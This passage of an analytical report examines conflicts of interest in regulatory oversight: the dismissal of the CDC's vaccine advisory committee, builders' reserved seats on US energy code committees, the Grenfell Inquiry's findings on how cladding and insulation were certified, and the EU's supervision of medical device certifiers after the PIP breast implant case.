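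Kennedy gave conflicts of interest as the main reason for removing every member of the CDC's vaccine advisory committee. He announced the change in *RFK Jr.: HHS Moves to Restore Public Trust in Vaccines* (Kennedy, 2025), first published in the Wall Street Journal, under a heading about avoiding such conflicts. According to *Kennedy Removes Every Member Of Committee That Advises CDC On Vaccines* (ASCP, 2025), a news round-up, he called the committee a "rubber stamp" for vaccines and said "persistent conflicts of interest" had plagued it.

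He had earlier told senators that 97% of the committee's members had conflicts. According to Kanter, Mankowitz and Lurie (2025), in *Conflicts of Interest in Federal Vaccine Advisory Committees*, that figure came from a congressional report published in 2000 about a single vaccine. They used the government's database of members' disclosures to calculate how common conflicts were at 99 voting meetings between 2000 and 2024.

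| Period | Voting attendees with a reported conflict | Attendees who recused themselves |
|---|---|---|
| 2000–2007 | 27.8% | 0.3% |
| 2008–2015 | 13.1% | 0.9% |
| 2016–2024 | 6.2% | 2.1% |

The yearly average conflict rate fell from 42.8% in 2000 to 5.0% in 2024. A typical meeting has 13 or 14 voting members, so the rate for 2016–2024 means less than one conflicted person per meeting on average. Most of the conflicts involved research support. Since 2016, fewer than 1% of attendees have reported consulting fees, and fewer than 1% have reported shares, royalties or other ownership.

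Kennedy's complaint is better supported for the early 2000s, when over a quarter of attendees reported a conflict and almost none withdrew. This does not prove that they broke the rules, because the database includes past relationships, while the committee expects members to withdraw only over current ones.

Self-reported data can miss conflicts or exaggerate them. Members may have listed relationships that the CDC would not treat as conflicts, and Kanter, Mankowitz and Lurie note that the definition may have widened over time, which would make the recent rates look too high. Lurie is a former FDA official who now works for a consumer group, but anyone can check the result against the disclosures, which the CDC put online three months before the dismissals.

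The records of the dismissed members fit the trend. Only one of the 17 had reported potential conflicts, according to Think Global Health's *Transparency misinterpreted*. She specialized in children's infectious diseases, had run vaccine trials, and withdrew from discussions and decisions on vaccines related to her research. Under the committee's rules, a member with a conflict over one vaccine must also stay out of votes on the manufacturer's other products and on vaccines that compete directly with it, according to the CDC's *Conflicts of Interest Disclosures of ACIP Members*.

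CIDRAP's *Kennedy removes all ACIP members, eyes replacements* pointed out that Kennedy's statement on the dismissals identified no conflicts among the sitting members. HHS also gave a non-financial reason. The Biden administration had appointed all 17 members, including 13 in 2024, so the new administration would have had to wait until 2028 to choose a majority, according to ABC7 New York's *RFK Jr. says he is removing all 17 members*. Although the disclosures can't show Kennedy's real motive, they do show that reported financial conflicts were a poor reason for dismissing the whole committee, since recusing or replacing one member would have dealt with them.

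Supporters of the dismissals have a different argument, which the disclosures can neither confirm nor refute. In *My Perspective on the ACIP Lawsuit*, a lawyer's defence of the decision, Siri contends that the old members cared almost exclusively about promoting vaccines and paid little attention to safety. On his account, the new committee was at least a step towards balance. Experts can share an outlook without sharing a source of income. But supporters need to show that the old committee misjudged the evidence on particular vaccines, since agreement among specialists may just mean that the evidence is strong. The argument also supports appointing qualified people with a wider range of views, so it depends on whom Kennedy chose instead.

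Critics objected to both the dismissals and the replacements. The head of the American Public Health Association called the firings a "coup", according to Epocrates' *RFK Jr abruptly dismisses all members of CDC vaccine panel*, and the president of the American Medical Association warned that preventable diseases could return faster. Democrats on the Senate health committee opened an investigation. They wrote to Kennedy that the new vaccine panel was basing its recommendations on "pseudoscience", according to Fierce Pharma's *Conflicts of interest at CDC's ACIP were at 'historic low'*.

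### The court case and the stalled committee

The American Academy of Pediatrics and other medical groups sued, and on 16 March 2026 Brian Murphy, a federal judge in Massachusetts, suspended the appointments of 13 new members. He concluded that Kennedy had not met the Federal Advisory Committee Act's balance requirement and had picked "distinctly unqualified" people (Raymond, 2026, *US appeals court weighs block on Kennedy’s vaccine panel appointments*). Murphy also set aside the new committee's votes, including those weakening recommendations on hepatitis B and COVID-19 vaccines, and blocked a CDC decision to cut the number of routine childhood vaccines.

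The judge based the ruling on the qualifications and balance of the replacements, not on whether the old members had conflicts. Siri blames the Justice Department for the finding, saying its lawyers never gave the court the new members' CVs or evidence of their experience. Retsef Levi, one of the suspended members, questioned whether a judge was qualified to assess them, according to tdefender's *HHS Seeks New Vaccine Advisers*, from the newsletter of a group that has tried to join the case.

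The government filed its appeal on 29 April, more than six weeks after the order, according to the case history in Georgetown Law's *American Academy of Pediatrics et al. v. Kennedy et al*. It challenged only the suspension of the 13 members. Even if the government wins, the order will continue to block the committee's votes and the shorter childhood schedule.

At the hearing on 6 October, some of the three appeal judges were troubled by how Murphy had written the order. Chief Judge David Barron said it did not explain why the law permitted or justified blocking the appointees. A lawyer for the medical groups replied that the suspension protected public health.

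The two sides also disagree about why the committee cannot meet. The government's lawyer, Matthew Zorn, argued that the order was keeping the committee from its work because any new members Kennedy appointed could face the same challenge. The medical groups answered in the American Academy of Pediatrics' *Plaintiffs Response to Motion for Early Argument* (2026) that nothing in the order stopped Kennedy from appointing other people during the appeal. Siri, who supports the dismissals, agrees with the medical groups on this point. A new panel might well be challenged in court, but Kennedy could reduce that risk by choosing members whose expertise and range of views were easy to defend.

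The CDC invited nominations for new members on 30 October. By then it had cancelled three meetings and scheduled the next for 24–26 February 2027, according to Jaxen's *Health Officials Miss Childhood Vaccine Safety Report Deadline*, a newsletter sympathetic to Kennedy's policies. The appeal was still pending in mid-November, and Kennedy had not seated any replacements by early December, according to Money Talks News' *RFK Jr.’s Vaccine Panel Is Frozen*.

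Existing recommendations for most common vaccines still stand, but new products have no committee to consider them. The FDA approved Moderna's mRNA flu vaccine for people aged 50 and over in August 2026. Without the committee's recommendation, private insurers don't have to cover it, and one 63-year-old man with asthma paid $40 for his dose. IBTimes UK's *Americans Could Face Years of Paying Out of Pocket for New Vaccines* reports that if the committee recommends the vaccine in 2027, many private plans may not have to cover it until January 2029.

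## House builders' seats on US building code committees

For years the house builders' trade association, the National Association of Home Builders (NAHB), nominated four of the 11 voting members on committees that review the US building code rules for new homes. Industry representatives on the FDA's opioid committees, by contrast, can speak but not vote. The US Department of Energy estimates how much energy each new edition of the model energy code would save, so one possible effect of the builders' seats can be measured.

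### How a proposal gets into a model code

The ICC revises its codes every three years. The International Code Council (2021) described the usual steps in a letter to three members of Congress:

1. Anyone may propose a change, and ICC staff send it to the relevant committee.
2. The committee hears testimony, then approves, amends or rejects the proposal.
3. Anyone may comment on the committee's decision. Government officials discuss the comments at a second hearing and vote on what goes forward.
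4. Officials vote online on the final text, and the ICC's board confirms the result.

The officials who vote in the last two steps work for public agencies and must have no financial stake in the outcome. States and cities then choose whether to adopt the code and may amend it.

Committees decide by simple majority. The 12-person residential committees have 11 regular votes, because the chair votes only to break a tie. Overturning a committee's decision takes two-thirds of the officials, ICC vice-president Michael Pfeiffer told the trade publication Green Building Advisor (2019). He said the rule gives weight to the committee's expertise. Under this rule, a proposal supported by 60% of officials passes only if the committee approved it.

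Four committed opponents can sharply reduce a proposal's chance of passing an 11-vote committee, as the earlier bloc-vote calculation showed.

### The agreement with the builders

In 2019 the New York Times revealed an unpublished agreement that guaranteed the National Association of Home Builders (NAHB) four of the 11 voting seats on two committees, according to Pro Builder's *Undisclosed ICC Agreement With NAHB Allegedly Thwarts More Stringent Building Codes* (2019). A letter from the International Code Council (ICC) shows that the two organisations signed the agreement on 9 February 2002 and amended it on 28 September 2005, and that the ICC's board extended it to the energy code in May 2011. HuffPost's *ICC in a Pickle After Developers Argue City Voting Rights* (2021) instead dates the original deal to 2011.

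The original agreement covered the International Residential Code, which applies to houses and to townhouses of up to three storeys. NAHB would nominate a third of the voting members on the code's committees for building, energy, mechanical and plumbing rules. In return, NAHB promised a "clear and definitive statement of support" for governments adopting the code. This support was valuable because the ICC had published its first set of national codes only two years earlier, and a model code has no force until a government adopts it. Ron Jones, a former NAHB board member, told the Times that the builders had taken the ICC hostage by threatening to promote other codes.

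The 2011 extension followed a vote that the builders lost. Energy rules for houses used to appear in both the residential code, whose energy committee included NAHB's nominees, and the International Energy Conservation Code, which had a 15-member committee. In 2010 government officials voted to make the residential code follow the energy code. The ICC then split the energy committee in two and gave the residential half the old residential committee's structure, including the four NAHB seats. This account comes from *12 Years of Energy Saving Progress Achieved by ICC Governmental Membership Voting*, a table of results that the ICC attributes to the Energy-Efficient Codes Coalition, which campaigns for stricter codes.

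Lawyers at Earthjustice, an environmental law firm, uncovered the terms by sending open-records requests to state and city employees on the ICC's board. The ICC eventually let one of the lawyers read the agreement and take notes. Pfeiffer said that everyone who worked on codes knew about the agreement, although the ICC had never published it. The ICC publishes committee rosters that identify trade-group representatives, so an outsider could have seen that builders sat on a committee, but not that NAHB had promised its political support in exchange for the seats.

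### Energy savings before and after 2011

According to figures in HuffPost that critics of the agreement often use, the 2009 edition was 11% more efficient than the 2006 code, and the 2012 edition was 37% more efficient than the 2006 code. Each of the next two editions raised efficiency by only about 1%.

The government's estimates broadly agree, except on the 37%. Lucas, Mendon and Goel (2013), in *Energy Use Savings for a Typical New Residential Dwelling Unit*, simulated the source energy, including fuel burned to generate electricity, that an average new home would use for heating, cooling, hot water and lighting. The total fell by 32%, from 153 million British thermal units a year under the 2006 code to 137 million under the 2009 code and 104 million under the 2012 code. The 37% includes a consultancy's estimate of the extra saving from closing a loophole that let builders relax other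 requirements by installing efficient equipment. The Department of Energy did not count that saving.

The Department of Energy estimated a saving of 0.87% for the 2015 edition (*Determination Regarding Energy Efficiency Improvements in the 2015 International Energy Conservation Code*, 2015) and 1.91% for the 2018 edition (*Final Determination Regarding Energy Efficiency Improvements*, 2019). The table below compares each edition with the one before it. The commercial figures come from the coalition's table.

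| Edition | Saving in homes | Saving in commercial buildings | Committee for residential energy rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | 10.5% | 7.7% | no NAHB quota on the energy code |
| 2012 | 24.1% | 10.4% | no NAHB quota on the energy code |
| 2015 | 0.87% | 11.5% | NAHB nominates 4 of 11 |
| 2018 | 1.91% | 5.3% | NAHB nominates 4 of 11 |
| 2021 | 8.79% | 11% | NAHB nominates 4 of 11 |
| 2024 | 6.80% | – | no reserved seats |

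The drop after 2012 is less damning than it looks because the two editions before it were unusual. A chart of code changes since 1975, *Estimated Improvement in Residential & Commercial Energy Codes* (2022), shows changes of less than 2% in 1993, 2003 and 2006, and a saving of 5.6% in 2004. Bill Fay, who directs the Energy-Efficient Codes Coalition, told Construction Dive that the code hardly tightened between 1986 and 2006. The federal government did much to bring about the jump in 2012. According to comments in the Department of Energy's *Updating State Residential Building Energy Efficiency Codes* (2012), the department had set a goal of a 30% improvement and proposed the overhaul of the residential rules itself. The next improvement would probably have been smaller regardless of who sat on the committee.

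Diminishing returns are another possible explanation. Lucas and his colleagues estimated that a home needed 68 million British thermal units for heating under the 2006 code and 34 million under the 2012 code. With less heating energy left to save, another layer of insulation would save less but cost about as much to install.

The energy committee for commercial buildings kept its 15-member structure in 2011, and commercial rules continued to tighten in 2015 and 2018 under the same final voting procedure. A general loss of interest in energy efficiency therefore can't explain the residential slowdown. But unlike the residential rules, the commercial rules had not recently made a 24% jump, so commercial buildings may have had more low-cost savings left.

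The officials' votes are more direct evidence. According to the coalition's table, a majority of officials supported stricter residential measures in both the 2015 and 2018 cycles but fell short of the two-thirds needed to overturn the committee. If the table is right, the committee's rejections kept those measures out of the code. The 2010 votes are consistent with this. The officials approved stricter rules recommended by the energy code's committee, which had no NAHB quota, and overturned recommendations against efficiency from the residential code's energy committee, which had one.

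None of this shows how NAHB's four nominees voted. NAHB's chairman, Greg Ugalde, said they made their own decisions and did not vote as a bloc. In 2015, NAHB boasted that committees had agreed with it on 81% of the 259 proposals on which it took a position, and that only 6% of those it opposed got through the hearings intact. Those figures don't separate the effect of its seats from the effect of its arguments.

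Builders could also win without the quota. A package called the Thirty Percent Solution failed in 2008 after NAHB and two manufacturers opposed it, according to Green Building Advisor's *Energy code gets slightly more stringent*. The coalition's table shows that supporters of stricter rules at those hearings fell short of the two-thirds vote needed to overturn committee recommendations. The voting threshold may therefore have mattered as much as the builders' seats.

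### The case for giving builders a vote

NAHB argues that the agreement gives a reasonable voice to the people who must build to the code. Builders know what a measure costs and whether crews can install it properly, and their customers pay for mistakes. Strict rules can also defeat their own purpose. NAHB told Congress in *Rush to Build New Homes to 2021 IECC Exacerbates Affordability Crisis* (2024) that the 2021 energy code would price people out of new homes and leave them in older, less efficient ones.

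A smaller energy saving could therefore be the better decision, and the Department of Energy's percentages can't show whether it was. Builders' cost claims also need checking. Anne Anderson, a longtime NAHB member, told HuffPost that insulation costing $1,000 and saving $42 a year would take 100 years to pay for itself. At those prices, the payback would take about 24 years, ignoring interest and changes in energy costs. That is too long for a buyer who expects to move in ten years, but many houses last much longer than 24 years.

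The International Code Council told Congress that builders did not have disproportionate control. NAHB's nominees went through the same review as other applicants, and a board of 18 elected government officials made the appointments. Other groups had similar arrangements. A swimming-pool association nominated a third of the pool code committee, and the American Gas Association proposed half of the fuel gas committee. These examples show that the ICC treated reserved seats as normal, but not that they were harmless. The ICC acknowledged that it had not analysed how changes in committee membership affected the energy code.

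In a letter sent on 2 February 2021, the International Code Council's main defence was that government officials had the final vote. A month later, its board abolished the officials' vote on the energy code.

### A surge of government voters

The change began with the November 2019 vote on the 2021 edition. The Energy-Efficient Codes Coalition and the US Conference of Mayors, frustrated by two editions with little progress, encouraged cities to register more of their eligible staff. Hundreds applied, including officials from sustainability, health and housing departments. The Alliance to Save Energy's *EECC's Opening Chapter*, an account from the campaign's side, credits a national recruitment drive and a single voting guide.

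The officials voted about three to one for stricter rules. They approved more than 20 proposals that the residential and commercial energy committees had recommended rejecting. The Department of Energy's *Analysis Regarding Energy Efficiency Improvements in the 2021 International Energy Conservation Code* (2021) estimated that homes would use 8.79% less source energy under the new edition. Diminishing returns therefore can't fully explain the smaller savings from the previous two editions, since substantial savings were still available once officials had enough votes to overrule the committees.

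In February 2020, the NAHB asked the ICC to re-examine the eligibility of many voters (NAHB, 2020). Builders and the gas association also appealed against 25 measures. Anderson sat on the three-member appeals board, which overturned five of the measures, including a requirement for wiring to charge electric vehicles. He said the board could not find enough evidence that any voters were ineligible, and a separate ICC review found no irregularities.

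The builders had a better argument about expertise. Anderson recalled that the author of one proposal on battery storage had found a mistake in it and asked officials to vote it down, but they approved it anyway. Energy advocates had recommended the proposal in their voting guide, so some officials may have followed the guide without studying the text. Officials with no financial stake can still be strongly committed to one side, particularly if their job is to reduce a city's emissions. However, NAHB was poorly placed to object to voting guides in general, since in 2018 one of its executives had praised the association's own guides.

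### Replacing the vote with a committee

The appeals board suggested developing the energy code as a standard, through a committee and without a final vote by officials. Anderson said another member had the idea, and NAHB denied asking for it. At the ICC's long-term planning committee, NAHB executive Craig Drumheller moved to support the change. The motion passed eight to six, with two abstentions, and would still have passed by one vote if he had recused himself.

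HuffPost reported that 75% of written comments opposed the plan, and that builders sent 54% of those in favour. The Department of Energy said the need for the change was unclear, according to Energy News Network's *Code council approves plan to limit city state input despite pushback* (2021). The American Institute of Architects feared the plan would slow progress on climate change. Supporters replied that energy rules had become too technical for a mass vote and that a committee would have time to debate them. NAHB welcomed the board's decision in March 2021.

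Under the new process, the ICC's board appoints separate residential and commercial committees from nine interest categories. Government officials chair them and hold a third of the seats. No organisation has reserved seats, according to Green Building Advisor's *Code Writers Adopt New Rules*, but the NAHB agreement continued to apply to the rest of the residential code. The change ended the builders' guaranteed places on the energy committee and the vote in which thousands of officials could overrule it.

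The 2024 edition was the first under these rules, and the Department of Energy (2024) estimated its energy saving in homes at 6.80%. That is less than the 2021 edition's saving but well above those of the 2015 and 2018 editions, so the new committee did not bring back the stagnation that critics feared. The committee's membership may not be the only reason, because the ICC had also promised that every new edition would be more efficient than the last.

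The 2024 edition is still the latest residential code on the Department of Energy's list of determinations, so there is only one result by which to judge the new process. States have until 30 December 2026 to certify that they have compared their own energy rules with that edition, but they can decide not to adopt it.

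## The Grenfell Inquiry's findings on the bodies that tested and certified cladding

A strict building code does little good if products are wrongly judged to meet it. On 14 June 2017 a fire spread up the outside of Grenfell Tower, a London block of flats, and killed 72 people. It spread so fast mainly because the tower was clad in aluminium panels with a core of polyethylene, a plastic that burns readily. A respected certifier had approved the panels. *The testing and marketing of key products* (2024), a volume of the Grenfell Tower Inquiry's final report, traces how manufacturers obtained the test results and certificates they used to sell such products.

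### From fire test to building approval

Under the government guidance in Approved Document B, builders could show in two main ways that the outside walls of a block over 18 metres tall were safe. They could choose materials that each met a set standard. The surface of a cladding panel needed Class 0, a British rating based on two small-scale tests, or class B on a European scale from A1 (the safest) to F. Insulation had to be of "limited combustibility", which ruled out plastic foams. Alternatively, builders could use a test called BS 8414, in which a laboratory sets fire to a full-size section of the complete wall. A pass covered only the combination of materials tested.

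Few builders could judge the test data themselves, so they relied on several other organisations:

- Laboratories burned samples and reported the results. For many years only the Building Research Establishment (BRE), a government agency until its privatisation in 1997, could run the full-size wall test in the UK. BRE had also devised the test, and it drafted changes to Approved Document B for the government.
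- The British Board of Agrément (BBA) reviewed a manufacturer's evidence and, for a fee, certified what the product could do and which rules it met.
- Local Authority Building Control (LABC), a membership organisation for councils' building inspectors, ran a separate approval scheme. Its certificates were meant to spare inspectors in England and Wales from checking the same product again.
- Building inspectors approved each building. They worked for councils or for private bodies, of which the largest was NHBC.
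- The UK Accreditation Service (UKAS) accredited certifiers and monitored their work.

Applicants paid for most of this testing and approval. Manufacturers paid for their tests and certificates, and developers could choose between the council's inspectors and a private one.

### How the cladding got its certificate

Arconic, a metals company, made the panels in France and sold them as Reynobond 55 PE. Installers could rivet the panels flat to a frame or, as at Grenfell Tower, hang them on hidden rails after a specialist firm had folded them into shallow trays called cassettes.

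In December 2004 a French laboratory, CSTB, tested Arconic's panel in both riveted and cassette forms. The riveted form achieved class B. The laboratory stopped the cassette test after about 14 minutes because the panel was giving off too much heat, and could not classify it. Arconic's staff later said they had regarded this as a freak result, but the company did not repeat the test until 2011. In the meantime it told customers that the panels were class B however they were fixed. The riveted result was also doubtful, because Claude Wehrle, who handled fire certification at Arconic, wrote in a 2016 email that the company had passed by "arranging" the system.

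Arconic needed a BBA certificate to sell to British housing projects. One of its sales managers thought these projects could make up half of its UK market. During negotiations the BBA reduced its price and agreed to certify the panel without limiting the certificate to one method of fixing. In May 2007 a BBA project manager asked for fire data on the standard polyethylene panel. Wehrle sent the riveted result and did not mention the cassette test, although the contract required Arconic to disclose all its test data. The Inquiry concluded that he had deliberately and dishonestly misled the BBA.

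The BBA could have spotted the gap in its fire data from documents it already held. CSTB's report stated that the class B rating applied only to riveted panels, and the BBA had separate structural data for riveted and cassette panels, but it never asked for fire data on cassettes. Its only British fire test results were for a version of the panel with a fire-retardant core. In January 2008 it nevertheless certified that the panels "may be regarded as having a Class 0 surface", without distinguishing between the two cores or the two methods of fixing. The BBA had asked BRE for advice about the back of the panel, but withdrew the request before BRE could answer.

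Later tests contradicted the certificate, but Arconic did not tell the BBA about them.

| Period | Laboratory classification | What the BBA did |
|---|---|---|
| 2004–2008 | Riveted: B. Cassette: none | Certified both forms in January 2008 |
| 2011 | Riveted: B. Cassette: E, issued in October | Confirmed the certificate in June |
| 2014 | Both E in January. Riveted C and cassette E in December | Kept asking Arconic for information |
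| 2015 | Riveted: C. Cassette: E | Completed its review in January without the information |
| August 2017, after the fire | No new classification | Reissued the certificate, still giving class B |

By January 2015 the BBA had written to Arconic at least twelve times to ask whether anything had changed. The employee handling the review had joined a few months earlier with a degree in materials engineering but no knowledge of cladding or fire regulations. Nobody at the BBA was a trained expert in how materials react to fire. On 22 January senior staff decided to finish the review using publicly available information, a decision the Inquiry called "inexplicable". The BBA had a backlog of reviews, and it did not usually suspend a certificate when a manufacturer failed to answer.

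In February 2014 Wehrle told Arconic's sales staff that every form of the panel was class E and that they could no longer use the old class B rating. Two months later the company's UK sales representative sent the BBA certificate to the cladding contractor for Grenfell Tower without mentioning the change. Arconic confirmed the order for the tower's panels on 18 March 2015, eight weeks after the BBA decided to close its review. If the BBA had suspended the certificate in January, the contractor might have reconsidered, although the project team had already chosen the panels.

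### How the insulation got two certificates

Kingspan's K15, a plastic foam, made up only about 5% of the insulation on Grenfell Tower, and Kingspan did not know it was there. But K15's apparent success had led a competitor, Celotex, to enter the market for high-rise insulation, and Celotex supplied most of the foam on the tower. K15 is also a useful case because BRE, the BBA, LABC and NHBC all dealt with it.

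In May 2005 a wall containing Kingspan's K15 foam passed BRE's full-size test. Kingspan had paired the foam with a non-combustible board that no builder would have used as cladding. It hoped BRE would support the foam's use behind other non-combustible materials, but BRE declined. In 2006 Kingspan changed the foam's chemistry and perforated its foil covering, but kept using the 2005 result to sell the new version. Four walls containing the new foam failed the test in 2007 and 2008. Ivor Meredith, a Kingspan engineer, described the first of these tests as a "raging inferno".

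BRE staff told Meredith unofficially that the foam had kept burning after the flame source went out. Officially, BRE said that the wall as a whole had failed and that no single component was to blame, which was a defensible description of a test on a complete wall. Kingspan wanted the private comments kept out of the report, and BRE agreed. The Construction Index, a trade news site, published extracts from the Inquiry's findings that include other examples of BRE helping its customers. During a test in March 2014, a recording captured the manager of BRE's test hall advising Meredith on how to argue about the results. BRE had never trained the manager in independence or impartiality.

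The BBA issued its first certificate for K15 in October 2008. Kingspan had not told it that the foam tested in 2005 was obsolete, or that walls with the new foam had failed four times. The BBA's first draft limited K15 to buildings up to 18 metres tall, which Meredith warned colleagues would be a "disaster". In the final version, the BBA instead advised readers to ask the certificate holder, Kingspan, about taller buildings. It also gave K15 a Class 0 rating that it had no test results to support, using text that Kingspan had copied from its own brochure.

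Two months later the BBA proposed clarifying that the 2005 test covered one particular construction on masonry walls. Philip Heath, Kingspan's technical manager, told his staff to "let the file gather dust". The BBA did not remove the advice to consult Kingspan until December 2013.

LABC approved K15 in May 2009. It had sent the assessment to Herefordshire council because Kingspan had a factory nearby. The council gave the job to David Jones, an inspector who had no training in fire testing and worked in a county with no buildings over 18 metres tall. Jones told LABC he was worried about taking it on. He said somebody there assured him that he could take the BBA certificate at face value, which LABC disputed but the Inquiry accepted. He met Heath and another Kingspan manager, relied on the certificate and a brochure, and read none of the test reports. He then wrote that K15 "can be considered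 a material of limited combustibility", which was false. A group of inspectors from other councils was supposed to check his work, but they asked only why LABC was approving K15 as a system rather than as a product.

Heath described the certificate as "GOLD" and, within days of its issue, told colleagues to stop fire testing K15. In September 2009 a director of Rockwool, a rival insulation maker, complained to LABC that the wording was wrong. LABC's technical director took five months to reply and then defended the certificate without checking it.

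Jones had relied on the BBA, which had relied on Kingspan's own text, so the two certificates were not the separate opinions they appeared to be to a builder. A second check reduces errors only if the second checker examines the evidence themselves.

NHBC's staff saw that the wording was wrong and in November 2014 called it "all garbage", but NHBC continued to accept K15 on tall buildings. In June it had given Kingspan two weeks to produce better test evidence, then let the deadline pass. John Lewis, its only qualified fire engineer, said that refusing K15 would have caused an uproar in the industry and achieved nothing, because council inspectors would have accepted it on the strength of the LABC certificate. The Inquiry did not accept this as an excuse. But Lewis had described a real weakness in letting developers choose their inspector, because a strict inspector could lose the work without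 making the building any safer. When NHBC tightened its policy in February 2015, Kingspan's lawyers threatened legal action.

### Dishonesty, incompetence and lack of independence

The Inquiry found "deeply entrenched and persistent dishonesty" at Kingspan and "serious incompetence" at the BBA and LABC. It also found that the BBA and LABC had compromised their independence by negotiating the wording of certificates with Kingspan. It made similar criticisms of Arconic and the BBA over the cladding. A reform aimed at only one of these failings would have left the others in place.

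Making the BBA more independent, even by paying for it entirely from public funds, would not have stopped Arconic from hiding the cassette test, because the BBA would still have needed someone to tell it that the result existed. Arconic's contract already required it to disclose test data, but the BBA had few ways to discover a breach and was reluctant to punish a manufacturer that ignored its questions. Laboratories could help by sending certifiers every result for a product, including failures.

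To guard against companies that test one version and sell another, certifiers could also buy products on the open market and retest them, as engineering colleges rechecked auditors' readings in the Gujarat trial. In July 2014 a wall containing K15 finally passed the full-size test again, but the foam tested was a trial version that Kingspan never sold. The company removed "trial" labels from the samples it sent to BRE, then used the result to market ordinary K15.

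Many of the BBA's and LABC's mistakes had simpler causes than conflicts of interest. A competent fire specialist would have noticed that CSTB's class B rating covered only riveted panels, or that no test supported K15's Class 0 rating. Changing who paid the BBA would not have given it such a specialist, and Jones would have been the wrong person to assess K15 even if Kingspan had had no financial interest in the result. Certifiers need qualified staff and a firm rule that a certificate lapses when the manufacturer stops answering questions.

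UKAS accreditation was meant to give some assurance that certifiers were competent. In LABC's case it undermined that assurance, because the manual for LABC's assessors treated a certificate from a UKAS-accredited body such as the BBA as a likely sign that a product was satisfactory. The final report also criticised UKAS's assessments for lacking rigour and relying too much on the candour of the organisations it was checking.

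The evidence that money influenced the checkers is stronger for some bodies than for others. The Construction Index's extracts include a finding that BRE sometimes put accommodating existing customers ahead of rigour. NHBC knew that rejecting K15 would have serious commercial consequences, and Lewis accepted that "working with" the industry instead of holding it to proper standards had a corrupting effect. LABC's scheme was partly a way of winning business. Council inspectors had to attract clients even though they were public employees, and Jones accepted that this commercial pressure might have affected his approach.

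The case against the BBA is less clear. It bargained over its price and let manufacturers rewrite its drafts, but ignorance and overwork could explain much of what it did. Showing a manufacturer a draft is also reasonable, because the company may spot factual errors, but the BBA was wrong to print the company's suggestions without evidence for them.

### Internal emails and disputed findings

Arconic rejected the criticism on the day the report came out. According to its statement, reproduced in Designing Buildings' *Product manufacturers respond to Grenfell inquiry phase 2 final report* (2024), the panels were safe to use as a building material and legal to sell, its test reports were publicly available, and it did not mislead any certification body. Kingspan admitted "wholly unacceptable historical failings" in part of its UK insulation business but said they had not caused the fire. Celotex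 said it had found problems unknown to its management at the time of the fire, and that later tests showed the wall system in its marketing literature met the safety criteria.

Arconic's denial is hard to reconcile with its own emails. In March 2010 Wehrle told colleagues to keep the cassettes' failure to reach class B "VERY CONFIDENTIAL". Claude Schmidt, the president of Arconic's French company, accepted in evidence that the company had deliberately concealed the cassettes' true performance from the market. The Inquiry also found that the European classifications did not appear on CSTB's public website until December 2014, and it questioned why a British buyer would have thought to look there.

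Unlike the records of FDA votes, documents like these show who proposed a misleading sentence, what that person knew at the time, and how colleagues reacted when the certifier accepted it. Kingspan stopped fire testing K15 just after LABC certified it, and this timing is good evidence that the company was using the certificate in place of a successful test.

Some motives remained uncertain. Wehrle and two other current or former Arconic employees refused to testify, citing a French law that restricts giving commercial information to foreign proceedings. The French government did not think the law applied to the Inquiry but could not promise them immunity from prosecution. The Inquiry therefore had to interpret Wehrle's emails without questioning him. It could not decide, for example, whether he meant to deceive anyone when he sent the BBA test data from a different product. Like any public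 inquiry in the UK, it also had no power to decide criminal or civil liability.

A larger limitation is that the Inquiry started from a disaster. It examined a few products closely but, unlike the Gujarat researchers, did not check a wider sample to see how many of the BBA's other certificates were wrong. It did find that the BBA had used the phrase "may be regarded as" Class 0 for other cladding panels, sometimes with proper test results to support it. The findings establish that several checks failed together for particular products, but they cannot show how often commercial certifiers make errors or how much of that error comes from applicants paying the certifier.

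### A single regulator and the government's response

The Inquiry recommended a single construction regulator that would also test products and certify that they met the rules. Manufacturers would have to give the regulator a product's full testing history, and each certificate would include the results that supported it. The Construction Index interpreted the plan as replacing private certification with state certification.

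This would partly address each of the main failings. The regulator would not have to compete for manufacturers' business, and a company that withheld test results from its certifier would be breaking a rule. But public ownership would not guarantee good work. BRE was still a government agency in 1991, when fire damaged the cladding of Knowsley Heights, a block of flats near Liverpool. After that fire, BRE recognised that the small-scale tests behind Class 0 were inadequate for judging cladding systems. The Inquiry found no evidence that BRE had told the government department responsible for the building regulations.

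In its February 2025 response, the government accepted a single regulator in principle but declined to let it test or certify products, arguing that these roles would create a new conflict of interest within the regulator. The objection is sound, because a regulator that had certified a dangerous product would have to investigate its own mistake. LABC's reply to Rockwool shows how badly an organisation can handle a complaint about its own certificate. But the government could avoid that conflict by giving certification to a separate public body. It decided instead to leave testing and certification with the existing organisations under stricter oversight, which keeps the conflict of interest created by manufacturers paying them.

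Other reforms have left less room for the practices the Inquiry described. In December 2018 England banned most combustible materials from the outside walls of new blocks of flats over 18 metres tall, which made it much harder to argue for a product like K15. Since October 2023 developers of high-rise homes in England have been unable to choose their own building inspector, so they cannot seek out a more lenient one. The new Building Safety Regulator oversees the work, but it may still have to judge materials from a certificate that the manufacturer paid for. In December 2025 the government published plans for the single regulator for consultation. The following month it moved the Building Safety Regulator out of the Health and Safety Executive, the workplace safety agency, as a step towards creating the single regulator.

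## Official investigations of device certifiers and Boeing's delegated reviewers

After a scandal over breast implants, the European Union kept using commercial certifiers for medical devices but supervised them more closely. The British government later chose to do the same for building products. The United States gives aircraft manufacturers an even more direct role in approval, with their own employees doing much of the checking. Several official investigations have traced how a dangerous piece of software on the Boeing 737 MAX passed through that system.

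### How a notified body checks a device maker

The maker of a higher-risk medical device chooses and pays its certifier, called a notified body. The notified body mostly audits the company's quality system, meaning its procedures for designing, making and checking products. For the riskiest devices, it also reviews the design and the clinical evidence. After issuing a certificate, it returns for regular surveillance audits.

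National authorities supervise notified bodies and can order dangerous products off the market, but in most cases no public agency examines a device before patients receive it. Nearly everything a notified body sees comes from the company it is checking. Auditing procedures works well for catching an honest manufacturer's mistakes, but a dishonest manufacturer can show the auditors one set of procedures and follow another.

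### The PIP breast implants

The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) sold silicone breast implants to several hundred thousand women around the world. TÜV Rheinland, a German notified body, certified the company from 1997. PIP's approved design specified medical-grade silicone gel, but the company secretly filled many implants with a cheaper gel made from industrial silicone. French inspectors discovered the substitution in March 2010, and the authorities stopped sales.

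TÜV Rheinland visited PIP eight times between 1998 and 2008 and announced every visit in advance, according to the EU Court of Justice's 2017 judgment in a case brought by Elisabeth Schmitt, a German patient. It never examined the company's business records or ordered an inspection of the implants in that period. Schmitt argued that delivery notes and invoices would have shown that PIP was not using the approved gel. Jean-Claude Mas, the company's founder, told police that he had ordered staff to hide the truth from the auditors.

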